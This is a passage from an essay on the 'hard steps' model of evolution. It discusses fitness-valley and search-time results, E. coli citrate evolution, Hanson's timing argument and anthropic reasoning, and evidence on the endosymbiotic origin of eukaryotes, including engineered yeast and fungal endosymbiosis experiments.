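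In Chatterjee and colleagues' basic model, a sequence performs a function if it is close enough to some ideal sequence. All other sequences are equally fit, so a lineage outside the target wanders at random. DNA has four letters, so two unrelated sequences agree at about a quarter of their positions. A wandering lineage that matches the ideal more closely than that tends to drift away, because more of the possible mutations reduce the match than increase it. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the search takes exponential time unless the target is broad enough to include sequences no more similar to the ideal than a random sequence would be. This holds even if the search starts only a few steps outside the target.

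Bacterial genes average about 1,000 letters. Suppose, very leniently, that a function works in any sequence that matches the ideal at half its positions. Only about one sequence in 10^64 does. Bacteria dividing every 20 minutes would have had fewer than 10^14 generations in 3.5 billion years, so even a population of 10^30 would have produced at most 10^44 cells, far fewer than 10^64. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that when a search starts far from the target and takes exponential time, running many such searches in parallel does not make it feasible. Having many targets scattered at random does not necessarily help either.

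The proof does not apply to every function, and it does not show that new genes are impossible. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an experiment that isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, from a pool of random sequences. Some functions may be common enough to find this way, at least in short sequences. For longer sequences, the proof implies that evolution usually needed a better starting point than a random sequence. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* applies a related search argument to the origin of complex cells.

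Artem Kaznatcheev has found a different obstacle, which can arise even if an improvement is always available. A population is on a local peak when no single mutation would make it fitter. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) considers landscapes in which each gene's effect on fitness can depend on two other genes. It shows that no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in a reasonable time on every such landscape, under the standard assumption in computer science that some problems of finding such a peak cannot be solved in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

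Kaznatcheev developed the argument in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes the interactions between genes as turning the mountain into a maze. A population on such a hard landscape could keep improving almost indefinitely, which would make evolution open-ended.

Kaznatcheev's result is about worst-case fitness landscapes, and nobody has shown that the landscapes behind the major transitions are among them. A population that fails to reach a peak may also still find a particular function on the way up. The result is therefore a reason to expect evolved designs to be imperfect, but it is weak evidence that any one transition was a hard step.

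### Ways around the obstacles

Recombination, the reshuffling of genes between individuals, can bring together mutations that arose in different lineages. It can also break up a finished combination when its carrier mates with an individual that lacks it. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little recombination can speed up valley crossing by up to several orders of magnitude compared with an asexual population, but a lot slows it down. The change happens when the recombination rate between the genes is about equal to the advantage of the finished combination. If recombination is frequent and the single mutations are harmful, the time to cross grows exponentially with population size, so a very large sexual population may never cross the valley.

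Recombination helps much less with the long searches. Chatterjee and colleagues note that it shortens them by at most a factor proportional to the length of the gene, while the search time grows exponentially with that length.

Gene duplication can make a new function easier to find, because the original gene can go on doing its job while the copy changes. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that duplication, or another rearrangement of the genome, can repeatedly produce starting sequences that are only a few mutations away from a new function. A single lineage that starts this close will probably still mutate away without reaching the function. But if the supply of such sequences continues, the number of attempts needed grows only as a power of the gene's length, even without help from selection.

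They also propose testing this by introducing a few mutations that destroy a protein's function and seeing whether many short searches recover it. In *Innovation in viruses*, very short, densely packed simulated genomes evolved in bursts separated by long waits for key innovations, even though their environment never changed. The results also suggest that duplications and other rearrangements are a source of such innovations.

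A changing environment can remove part of a valley. A mutation that is harmful now may have been useful when the food or the competitors were different, and if selection spread it then, the population no longer needs luck to get past that stage. In the worked example, each harmful mutation that selection spreads for another reason shortens the wait by a factor of up to ten million. Other organisms can also keep the environment changing, and experiments with digital organisms in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* indicate that complex traits emerge more readily when populations evolve in response to each other. Random variation in the traits of genetically identical organisms can also speed up valley crossing, according to the theory in *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*.

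### Citrate

Several of these factors worked together in living cells when an *E. coli* population evolved the ability to grow on citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that the bacteria gained this ability when a duplication switched on a transporter gene that they already had but were not using.

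Blount and colleagues divide the evolution of a new trait into three phases. In potentiation, earlier mutations make the trait possible. In actualisation, a specific mutation produces it, usually in a weak form. In refinement, the trait improves. The evidence for potentiation comes from replaying evolution from frozen samples. National Geographic reports that in all three sets of replays, the trait re-evolved more often from samples of later generations.

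One of the preparatory mutations changed citrate synthase, an enzyme that helps feed carbon into the cell's main energy-producing cycle. The change helped the bacteria grow on acetate, so selection could spread it long before any cell used citrate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* explains that the mutation later helped keep the weak citrate trait from dying out. In the worked example, a billion bacteria need ten million generations to assemble two mutations if the first one reduces fitness, whereas the citrate users appeared after about 31,000.

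Timing also mattered. Blount and colleagues report that the competition had eased by then because the supply of highly beneficial mutations in other traits had declined. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the lineage had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until competition eased.

Biologists often call this historical contingency, but the term has two meanings. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes unlikely events from events that depend on an earlier one and are quite likely once it has happened. The citrate trait was contingent in both senses. In another experiment with *E. coli*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) found that history can also close off possibilities (*Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially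 structured environment*).

The refinement phase was harder than one might expect for a step that reused an existing gene. Access to citrate increased the population several-fold, but bacteria that could not use it survived alongside those that could for about 10,000 generations. Blount and colleagues later founded 24 populations from citrate users and let them evolve for another 2,500 generations, half of them with citrate as their only food. Growth generally became faster, and the populations living on citrate alone accumulated more mutations. But some evolved bacteria were less fit than their ancestors, even in the broth in which they had evolved, and many cells were dying. The duplication had let the bacteria use citrate, but the rest of the cell was still poorly suited to living on it.

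## Can the dates of the transitions show which kind each was?

The dates of the major transitions put a rough limit on the number of hard steps. They usually don't show whether a particular step was a rare accident or a difficult design, because on planets where life completes all the hard steps, each step takes about equally long, however difficult it is.

### Picking locks against the clock

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, explained this with a puzzle. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a fixed order by trying combinations at random. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials with ten numbers each, so each lock is ten times as hard as the one before. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Hanson gives the average times in those successful attempts:

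| Lock | Average time with no deadline (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | | 0.24 |

Someone who saw only the successful attempts could identify the two easy locks by their short times. The other three would have similar times, although one is a hundred times as hard as another. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that takes a million years to open on average would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

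This happens because a hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in the hour. In any given minute, the four-dial lock has about a 1 in 600 chance of opening and the five-dial lock about 1 in 6,000, and neither chance changes noticeably over the hour. The five-dial lock therefore opens within the hour about a tenth as often, but when it does open, it is hardly more likely to open late.

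### The rule for planets

Suppose a planet is habitable for a time *T* and observers need *n* hard steps in a fixed order. Each step has a small constant chance per year, λ₁ for the first, λ₂ for the second and so on. The chance that the first step has happened by time *t* is about λ₁*t*. The chance that the first two have happened in order is about λ₁λ₂*t*²/2, because two random dates fall in the right order half the time. For all *n* steps, the chance is about the product of the rates times *t*ⁿ/*n*!.

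To find the chance of finishing by time *t*, given that life finishes at all, we divide this by its value at time *T*. The rates and the *n*! cancel, which leaves

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Dropping *n* points at random on a line of length *T* gives the same answer, since each point has a chance *t*/*T* of landing before *t*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces whose lengths all have the same distribution, so each piece has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). This is the expected gap between hard steps and the expected time left after the last one.

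The rule does not depend much on the simplifying assumptions. In *New Hard Steps Results* on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes how the statistician David Aldous extended it to steps whose chance per year starts near zero and grows steadily, and to histories that branch into many possible paths. Feoli and Rampone, in *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?*, object that the rule ignores the number of planets. They show that with many planets, the expected date of the first success is earlier and leaves more time afterwards. That is true of the first civilisation anywhere, but we have no evidence that ours is the first, and a typical successful planet still follows the rule.

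### How many steps fit

The Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and may stay so for another 1.1 billion, which makes a window of 5.5 billion. Humans appeared four fifths of the way through. If there were seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. Other numbers of steps give the following results:

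| Hard steps | Expected gap (billion years) | Chance of finishing as early as humans did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 14 | 0.37 | 4% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion |

The date when humans appeared is compatible with one hard step or seven, but not with dozens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a calculation by Waltham in which anything up to 12 steps falls within a 95 per cent confidence interval.

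A more exact count is not possible because the gaps vary so much from planet to planet, with a standard deviation nearly as large as their average. Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps from two gaps in Earth's history. The 1.1 billion years remaining gave about four, but the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gave between 6 and 26, with a central figure of 12.5.

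Several authors also cite the even spacing of the transitions as evidence for hard steps. Mills and colleagues doubt the hard-steps model but accept that this spacing makes it more plausible. The gaps between the five usual candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model predicts gaps that are equal on average, but in any one history they should be quite uneven. With four random gaps, the average length of the longest is about eight times that of the shortest. The real gaps are more regular than the model leads us to expect, perhaps partly because of how people chose the candidates. Hanson searched the fossil record specifically for major innovations at roughly equal intervals, and Carter settled on six steps partly because a list of transitions at such intervals was already available.

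### What each kind of step adds to the count

The invented partnership and pump each add one to *n*, although the partnership requires two microbes to meet and the pump requires five mutations at a single birth. The date of the partnership, on planets where it happened, has exactly the same distribution as the date of the pump on planets where that happened. If the pump were a million times less likely, far fewer planets would have it, but the distribution of its dates on those planets would not change.

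A complex design adds more than one step only if life can evolve part of it and keep that part. If the pump's five proteins could change one at a time, and each change spread, lasted, and took ten billion years on average, the pump would add five to *n*. Crossing a fitness valley counts as only one step because the intermediate forms soon die out. A population that gets three mutations into a five-mutation valley and fails has to start again, so its chance of crossing per year stays the same.

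The dates therefore limit only one sort of complexity step, the sort that life builds through a long series of hard, lasting stages. Shulman and Bostrom use this limit to reject the idea that luck sped up the evolution of intelligence evenly over the last few billion years. That would take hundreds or thousands of hard steps, and observers would then almost always appear just before their planet became uninhabitable. But a single accident or a single all-at-once design can be arbitrarily improbable without affecting the dates. Any number of easy stages is also possible, provided that together they do not take too long.

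A try-once event adds nothing to *n*. If it succeeds on a fraction *q* of planets, *q* multiplies both the chance of finishing by time *t* and the chance of finishing at all, so it cancels when we consider only the planets that finish. Shulman and Bostrom give a possible example. Suppose nervous systems evolve readily, but most early designs could never lead to human-level intelligence, and whichever design comes first takes over the available ways of life. Most planets would then get stuck with a poor design. The dates on the others would look normal, so we could not detect this kind of difficulty from them.

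An environment-gated step also adds nothing to *n*, but it shortens the time available for hard steps. If the planet needed two billion years to become suitable, the window for hard steps shrinks from 5.5 to 3.5 billion years, of which 2.4 billion have passed. The chance of finishing this early with seven hard steps then falls from 21 to 7 per cent. Carter considered an extreme case in which oxygen made the Earth suitable only in about the last billion years. With another billion to come, life is halfway through its window, which is consistent with one or two hard steps.

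The step that requires the right eye, hand, leg and stomach all at once, each from a growing range of versions, adds four to *n*, so it takes up four gaps on average. If there were also three ordinary hard steps, *n* would be seven, and this step would take half the window, or about 2.75 billion years. In Overcoming Bias' *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson suggests that the evolution of humans may have involved a step like this, but admits that it is hard to fit much of it into the last half billion years. A reader commenting on the post questions whether evolution works this way, since how an animal's stomach can change depends on the stomach it already has.

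### The last few million years

By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that there has been at most one hard step since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the other six would fall at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million years would be about 0.8 per cent.

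Hanson extends the claim to the last hundred million years, but this is less secure because, by the same calculation, the chance of a second hard step in that period is about 13 per cent.

The limit allows for one recent step, and the dates don't restrict how hard that step was. It could have been a lucky mutation, or a combination of brain changes that were useless on their own. Many *easy* changes could also have happened since the common ancestor.

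Catastrophes could weaken the limit. If an asteroid or an ice age wipes out the only lineage that has passed a hard step, life must pass that step again. Shulman and Bostrom explain that success then requires completing the steps and avoiding disasters in between, so the vulnerable steps will tend to have come close together. Dividing up the window to count the steps would then give too low a number. They think this effect is modest at plausible rates of disaster, because longer histories also offer more chances to complete the steps. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall are more open to a large effect. In their model, hard steps cluster towards the present if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, and the growth in complexity over the last 500 million years could include unrecognised hard steps.

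### Estimating how slow the steps were

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and estimated the average wait for each, whereas the usual approach is to assume that the steps were hard and estimate how many there were. They assumed that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and would remain habitable for a total of 5.2 billion years. Their main four-step version dated the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion and human intelligence to about the present.

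They used Bayesian statistics, which start with a spread of possible answers, called a prior, and adjust it to fit the data. Their prior gave equal weight to every tenfold range of average waits between the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide and ten billion billion years. For each combination of waits, they calculated how likely the observed dates were and divided by the chance that all the steps would finish before the Earth became uninhabitable. This corrects for the fact that nobody would be here to date the steps if they hadn't all finished in time.

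Very short expected waits for the transitions fit the dates badly. Long ones fit reasonably well, and making them longer still hardly changes the fit. With three steps (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), the prior gave a 27 per cent probability to waits short enough to give a planet like the Earth a better than 1 per cent chance of producing observers. Taking the dates into account reduced this to 0.2 per cent.

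Much of that result depends on the prior. The dates are evidence against short waits, but they cannot distinguish a wait of a hundred billion years from one of a billion billion. The prior includes waits many powers of ten longer than the life of the Earth, so most of the remaining weight ends up there. The paper acknowledges this and calculates that, with three steps, giving even a tenth of the weight to the possibility that observers had more than a 10 per cent chance of arising would mean assuming in advance that no step takes longer than 40 billion years on average. It considers that assumption unreasonably strict, given how little anyone knows about the processes.

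Better dates would not help much either. Even fossils showing that eukaryotes existed 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years for them to evolve. But finding that life began within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable, or finding a second, independent origin, would show that the origin of life was not extremely rare.

The estimates also don't distinguish chance events from intrinsically complex steps. Each transition enters the calculation as a single step with one average wait, so the dates would look the same for either kind. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rely mostly on complexity to argue that the waits could be enormous. If a transition needs one particular combination of many parts, each with two possible states, every additional part halves the chance of getting it. But they also predict that some puzzles about the origin of life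 and of eukaryotes will be solved only by allowing for extremely rare chance events.

Small, dim stars called red dwarfs can last about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable for complex life as the Earth, the hard-steps rule implies that a window 200 times as long would make success 40,000 times as likely with two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely with four. Most observers should then live around red dwarfs, but we do not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that red dwarf planets must be at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life, which astronomers may be able to check. Hanson and colleagues propose instead that civilisations which spread quickly will fill the universe long before most red dwarfs die, so observers have to appear early or not at all.

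### Could the planet explain the dates instead?

Mills and colleagues propose, as an alternative to hard steps, that each transition became possible when conditions at the Earth's surface changed. Humans would then have appeared near the end of the Earth's habitable lifetime because the period in which humans can live happens to fall there. Some transitions would seem unique only because the first lineage to make them kept others from doing so, or because other lineages that made them died out.

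Some dates fit this account well. Hanson had already noticed that the earliest fossils of large, complex cells date from about when oxygen built up in the air, and that the burst of animal evolution about 600 million years ago came soon after a severe ice age and the break-up of a supercontinent. He suggested that in each case a hard step had happened earlier, but its effects appeared only when the environment changed. Watson's account of oxygen-producing photosynthesis is similar, with an unlikely invention followed by a long planetary delay. Hard steps are then compatible with these dates, but the fossils no longer date the steps, so the spacing of the fossils is hardly evidence for them.

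Before Mills and colleagues put forward their environmental explanation, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested another version. They assumed that vertebrates could not live on land until oxygen reached roughly modern levels, about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates, about 340 million years ago. These assumptions made short waits much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on waits so long that a planet like the Earth would have less than a one in a trillion chance of producing intelligent life.

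That is only a partial answer, because the dates again cannot rule out long waits once we allow for seeing only successes. The test therefore shows that environmental delays are compatible with hard steps, but not whether hard steps are needed to explain anything.

The stronger reply is that if the planet set the pace, something has to explain why intelligent life took billions of years to evolve, about as long as the Sun takes to make the Earth too hot. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think rare chance events explain this coincidence, which Carter started from, more simply than a series of well-timed environmental changes. Carter replied that a hard step may itself have raised the oxygen level. He relied on the palaeontologist William Schopf, who suggested that sexual reproduction led to more diverse life, which buried more carbon in its remains and so left more oxygen in the air.

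There may also be a physical link between the two timescales. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a proposal by Mario Livio that complex life on land could not appear until an ozone layer blocked ultraviolet light, and that the time the layer took to form is related to how the star develops. If so, there would be less of a coincidence to explain.

Mills and colleagues make a good case that we do not need hard steps to explain the dates, but their case depends on showing that each environmental change was likely to happen when it did. Evidence that each transition followed quickly once its conditions were in place would strengthen it.

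### How to count our own existence

The timing model divides by the chance of success, and whether this is right depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main theories with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats people as random draws from those who exist, they should at first think heads and tails equally likely. Someone who then learns that their room is one of the first ten should be about 99 per cent sure of heads. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, they should at first think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that their room is one of the first ten then brings them to even odds.

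Self-sampling among evolved intelligent beings supports the division, because under that assumption success is no evidence of how hard the steps were, although the date of success is still informative. All the calculations so far have worked this way.

Self-indication weights each hypothesis in proportion to how many planets would produce observers if it were true. That number is proportional to the chance of success, so the weighting cancels the earlier division by that chance. Long waits then count against a hypothesis. A hard step with an average wait a million times longer is a million times less likely to have happened in time, so it gets a million times less weight. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied self-indication to their model, it ruled out extremely slow steps and favoured rates at which intelligence evolves reliably. They did not adopt it, partly because it would also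 make us practically certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers observed.

The date we appeared matters even under self-indication because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, few planets would have civilisations that appeared as late as ours if intelligence usually evolved very quickly. The best fit may be an intermediate difficulty, in which intelligence takes several billion years and evolves on many living planets but not all. Choosing between the two theories can therefore change our estimate of how hard the steps were, but either theory gives equal weight to an accident and an all-at-once design with the same average wait.

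## Was the merger behind complex cells a rare accident?

The merger that gave eukaryotes their mitochondria is the usual example of a rare accident in evolution. We can't tell from its date whether it was an accident or a difficult design, so the evidence has to come from cells. Biologists can look for living cases of one prokaryote inside another, and in recent years they have also put bacteria into other cells by hand.

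### What happened in the merger

The host was an archaeon and the guest was a bacterium related to the alphaproteobacteria, a large group that still exists. The host's closest known living relatives are the Asgard archaea. Their genomes encode versions of some of the proteins that eukaryotes use to build their internal skeleton and move membranes around.

The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon and kept dividing there, and the host's daughter cells inherited some of the guests. Over many generations, the guest lost genes, many of which moved into the host's chromosomes. As a result, eukaryotes have more genes of bacterial than of archaeal origin, according to Raval, Garg and Gould (2022), in *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology*. The guest also began to supply the host with ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, using a protein in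 the guest's membrane that swaps ATP for ADP, its spent form. By the time of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, the guest had become a mitochondrion, and the cell also had a nucleus, internal membranes and sex.

Biologists broadly agree on what the two partners were and that this last common ancestor had mitochondria. Some long thought that certain single-celled eukaryotes had never had mitochondria, but these cells turned out to contain shrunken remnants of them.

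Biologists disagree about whether the merger came before or after the other features of complex cells. On "mitochondria-late" accounts, the host had already evolved much of the eukaryotic cell's internal structure before it took in the bacterium. On "mitochondria-early" accounts, the host was a simple prokaryote and the other features evolved afterwards. Raval and colleagues favour an early merger, partly because electron microscope images of an Asgard archaeon show a tiny cell with no such internal structure, living in partnership with bacteria. This is only modest evidence, because an organism alive today may differ a lot from a relative that lived some two billion years ago.

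Nobody knows how the bacterium got in, either. The host may have wrapped its membrane around the bacterium to eat it (phagocytosis). The bacterium may have invaded as a parasite, or the two may have lived side by side, feeding on each other's waste, until one slowly enclosed the other. Many theories assume this last route because mitochondria are so useful now. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, warn against this inference because a partnership can begin as exploitation and become useful later. They think the bacterium more likely began as a parasite or as prey that survived being eaten.

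The rarity of the merger depends partly on how the bacterium entered its host. Parasites that regularly invade their hosts would have created a great many opportunities for a merger, whereas a cell that normally takes nothing in might have engulfed a bacterium only once.

### Would two random microbes work together?

In *Metabolic compatibility and the rarity of prokaryote endosymbioses*, Libby, Kempes and Okie (2023) used genome-scale metabolic models to estimate how often a bacterium that gets into an archaeon could live there. Such a model lists the chemical reactions that an organism's genes allow, and a computer uses it to calculate whether and how fast the organism can grow on a given set of nutrients. They used three collections of 818, 1,637 and 5,587 prokaryote models, and analysed each separately in case the results depended on how the models were built.

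They drew 100,000 random pairs from each collection and tried each microbe as the host and then as the guest. The guest could take in only what was available inside the host. The surroundings contained every nutrient that either partner needed to grow alone, so any failure came from putting one cell inside the other.

They divide the history of a new partnership into three stages. In the viability stage, the partners have to be able to grow and reproduce together. In the persistence stage, the pair has to survive changes in its surroundings and compete with other organisms, including its own free-living ancestors. In the evolvability stage, it needs enough useful mutations to adapt and spread.

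Between 56 and 66 per cent of the combinations could grow, and in 84 to 92 per cent of pairs at least one of the two arrangements worked. Combinations usually failed because the host could not carry some nutrient in or some waste product out. Libby and colleagues took 15,000 failures from each collection and let the hosts transport every compound, which repaired between 82 and 100 per cent of them. Most of these needed only one extra transporter, although it usually had to be for one specific compound.

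Persistence was much harder. When one nutrient at a time disappeared, the pair and both ancestors had the same fate in 93 to 97 per cent of tests, so having two sets of reactions gave the pair little extra protection. The pair did even worse on growth, and was slower than the host alone in 85 to 94 per cent of cases and slower than the guest alone in 88 to 92 per cent. This comparison might seem unfair because a pair has two cells to feed. But when all three were put in the same surroundings, using two of the collections, the pair was still slower than both ancestors in 88 per cent of cases and outgrew the free-living guest in fewer than 1 per cent.

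The size of the disadvantage matters too. In the smallest collection, when the free-living host outgrew the pair, it grew 67 per cent faster on average. While such a host doubles, the pair multiplies only about 1.5 times, so in a crowded population the pair leaves roughly three quarters as many descendants per generation as the host. By the fitness-valley calculation, a family with that handicap has only about four members in total before it dies out, so a helpful mutation has very little time to arise.

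Libby and colleagues then tested how well 1,000 of the slow-growing pairs could evolve by trying every mutation that raised the capacity of one reaction. Such mutations in the guest's reactions were useful less often than when the guest lived on its own. Only about 5 per cent of the useful mutations in host reactions, and 17 to 18 per cent of those in guest reactions, raised the pair's growth rate above the ancestor's original rate. The ancestors could mutate too, and the pair's best mutation never beat theirs. This is probably because the pair has to make the material for two cells, so speeding up one often leaves the other limiting growth.

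On this evidence, most new partnerships could have started but few could have lasted. So if bacteria often got into archaea, the bottleneck was forming a partnership that lasted, but if they almost never did, the bottleneck was getting in.

The models cannot distinguish between these two cases, because they assume that one cell has already entered the other. They also cover only metabolism and pair organisms at random, although the real partners may have exchanged nutrients for a long time before they merged. The collections hold too little data on archaea to test the combination that occurred. Libby and colleagues doubt that metabolism is the whole explanation, because many eukaryotes have bacteria living in their cells, and it is not obvious why metabolism should restrict eukaryotes so much less than prokaryotes.

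They think hundreds or thousands of prokaryotes living inside other prokaryotes may still be undiscovered, mostly where fast growth matters little, such as in nutrient-poor environments. They also suggest that some of the many bacterial genes in archaea are left over from failed partnerships. Both ideas imply that mergers were fairly common but lasting success was rare.

### Cells inside cells today

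Bains and Schulze-Makuch similarly argue from living examples that such a merger was not uniquely unlikely, because organisms have repeatedly evolved to live inside other organisms' cells. Reef-building corals contain algae, and about 10 to 15 per cent of all insects have bacteria in their bodies that provide essential nutrients. The amoeba *Pelomyxa* has no ordinary mitochondria, but it has bacteria that do a similar job. The introduction to *Genomic analyses of Symbiomonas scintillans* reports bacterial or archaeal partners in every major group of eukaryotes. *Volume electron microscopy reveals bacterial endosymbiosis within host mitochondria* describes bacteria living even inside mitochondria.

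Every host in these examples is a eukaryote. Many eukaryotes swallow bacteria as food, and some of the bacteria resist digestion. Eukaryotes also have internal compartments in which a guest can live under controlled conditions. These examples are therefore a poor guide to how often an archaeon would have acquired a guest two billion years ago. Prokaryotic hosts would be a much better guide, but biologists know of very few.

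The clearest case is in mealybugs, small sap-feeding insects. Their cells contain a bacterium called *Tremblaya princeps*, and each *Tremblaya* cell contains several cells of a different bacterium (López-Madrigal, Latorre and colleagues, 2015, *The link between independent acquisition of intracellular gamma-endosymbionts and concerted evolution*). The inner bacteria seem to have moved in more than once in mealybug history, although *Tremblaya* has no obvious way to swallow them. Libby and colleagues also mention bacteria on the bristles of a worm that lives near a deep-sea vent. Both places have a steady supply of nutrients, which fits Libby and colleagues' suggestion that such pairs last where they do not have to outgrow their rivals.

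Zachar and Boza consider such cases weak analogies for the origin of mitochondria. *Tremblaya* lives inside an insect's cells and has lost so much of its equipment that the inner bacterium is more the insect's partner than *Tremblaya*'s. In most other reported cases, the smaller cell is attached to the outside of the larger one or sits between its two outer membranes. Nobody has found a prokaryote living inside an archaeon. So the mealybug case shows that one bacterium can get inside another without phagocytosis, but not that a bacterium could easily get inside a free-living archaeon.

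As far as anyone knows, only eukaryotes perform phagocytosis. If the host needed it, the merger had to wait for a host with an elaborate cell skeleton and membranes, which would make it much less of an accident. Raval and colleagues call this requirement unsubstantiated. Libby and colleagues also doubt that lacking phagocytosis was as large a barrier as biologists once thought, since prokaryotes have turned out to have quite flexible membranes and internal skeletons. The mealybug bacteria support this view, but the lack of any known guest inside an archaeon is still evidence against it.

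#### Only one survivor, or only one success?

The best-known reason for thinking the merger extremely improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. Lane, in *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, calls the origin of the eukaryotic cell a unique event. Eugene Koonin, who reviewed that paper, had no doubt that all living eukaryotes share a common ancestor, but he was not convinced by the case for a unique origin. A common ancestor doesn't establish a unique origin, because other lineages may have started and died out. Booth and Doolittle (2015), in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, also say that the claim of a singular event "lacks rigorous evidential and statistical support".

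Several biologists think there were other such mergers. *Uniting sex and eukaryote origins in an emerging oxygenic world* suggests that living eukaryotes may come from a single successful "evolutionary experiment" whose parallels all went extinct. Zachar and Boza think other prokaryotes probably merged too over billions of years, given how often they live in close partnerships in mats and films. Bains and Schulze-Makuch allow for either possibility: other lineages arose and died out, or the first successful one prevented others from arising.

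*Breath-giving cooperation* objects to the pre-emption idea. It grants that later lineages might well have failed to invade niches that eukaryotes already occupied, but argues that we should still see some trace of them in the family tree of life, and we do not. This is evidence against rivals that survived somewhere, but much weaker evidence against rivals that died out completely, because a family tree built from the genes of living organisms would not include them.

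The later history of eukaryotes gives a more useful comparison. Eukaryotes have been able to swallow bacteria for well over a billion years, and huge numbers of bacteria have lived inside them. Yet Zachar and Boza count only two cases in which a captured bacterium became a new organelle, namely plastids and their counterparts in *Paulinella*. This suggests that having bacteria inside cells is not enough to produce organelles. It doesn't prove that the first merger was also unlikely, since a cell that already has mitochondria has less use for another energy supplier.

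### Arranging the accident in a laboratory

Researchers can now come close to carrying out the free-trigger test on a merger, by putting bacteria into cells that have never contained them.

Mehta, Supekova and colleagues (2018), in *Engineering yeast endosymbionts as a step toward the evolution of mitochondria*, put *E. coli* into baker's yeast and tried to make each partner need the other. The yeast was a mutant with faulty mitochondria, so it could not grow on glycerol, which yeast can use only by respiration. They removed a gene that *E. coli* needs to make vitamin B1, so that the bacterium would have to get the vitamin from the yeast. They also gave it a gene, taken from a bacterium that lives inside amoebas, for a protein that swaps ATP for ADP. Then they stripped the yeast of its cell walls, fused the two kinds of cell with a chemical, and grew them on glycerol with an antibiotic that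 killed any bacteria left outside the yeast.

Building a stable partnership took several attempts. Yeast with no mitochondrial DNA produced no colonies, probably because its defective mitochondria wasted too much ATP. With a less damaged mutant, most of the colonies on the plates were *E. coli* growing by itself. The partnership became stable only after the researchers added genes for three proteins from *Chlamydia*, a group of bacteria that live inside animal cells. These proteins probably stop the yeast from digesting the *E. coli*. The yeast, with bacteria inside, then grew for more than 40 doublings of about six hours each. Without the ATP-swapping protein, the few colonies that appeared stopped growing when moved to a fresh plate. When the stable cells went back to a glucose medium without the antibiotic, free-living *E. coli* appeared alongside the yeast.

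A related group did the same with photosynthetic cyanobacteria. *Engineering artificial photosynthetic life-forms through endosymbiosis* (Cournoyer, Altman and colleagues, 2022) reports partnerships that lasted at least 15 to 20 generations in the light. On glycerol, the yeast alone doubled about twice, yeast with unimproved cyanobacteria inside about ten times, and yeast whose cyanobacteria had the ATP-swapping protein about fourteen times, after which growth slowed. Adding proteins to protect the cyanobacteria from digestion helped in some combinations, but one combination died out sooner than the others. *Introducing carbon assimilation in yeasts using photosynthetic directed endosymbiosis* later extended the method to a standard laboratory yeast by deleting three of its genes, though the modified strain was only modestly compatible.

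In the yeast experiments, the researchers did far more than put a bacterium inside a yeast cell. They chose the food, damaged the yeast, made the bacterium dependent on it, and borrowed parts from bacteria that had long been adapted to life inside cells. Some of these parts may have been necessary only because yeast digests invading bacteria with machinery that the original archaeal host may not have had. Even so, the failures show that a bacterium and a eukaryotic cell do not form a working partnership just because they are put together.

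#### A partnership with nothing but a needle

In the experiment that comes closest to supplying the trigger alone, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024, *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*) softened the cell wall of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* with enzymes, then injected bacteria through an extremely fine hollow needle. The injection needed up to 6.5 times atmospheric pressure. They engineered the bacteria to carry a fluorescent label, but not to suit their new host.

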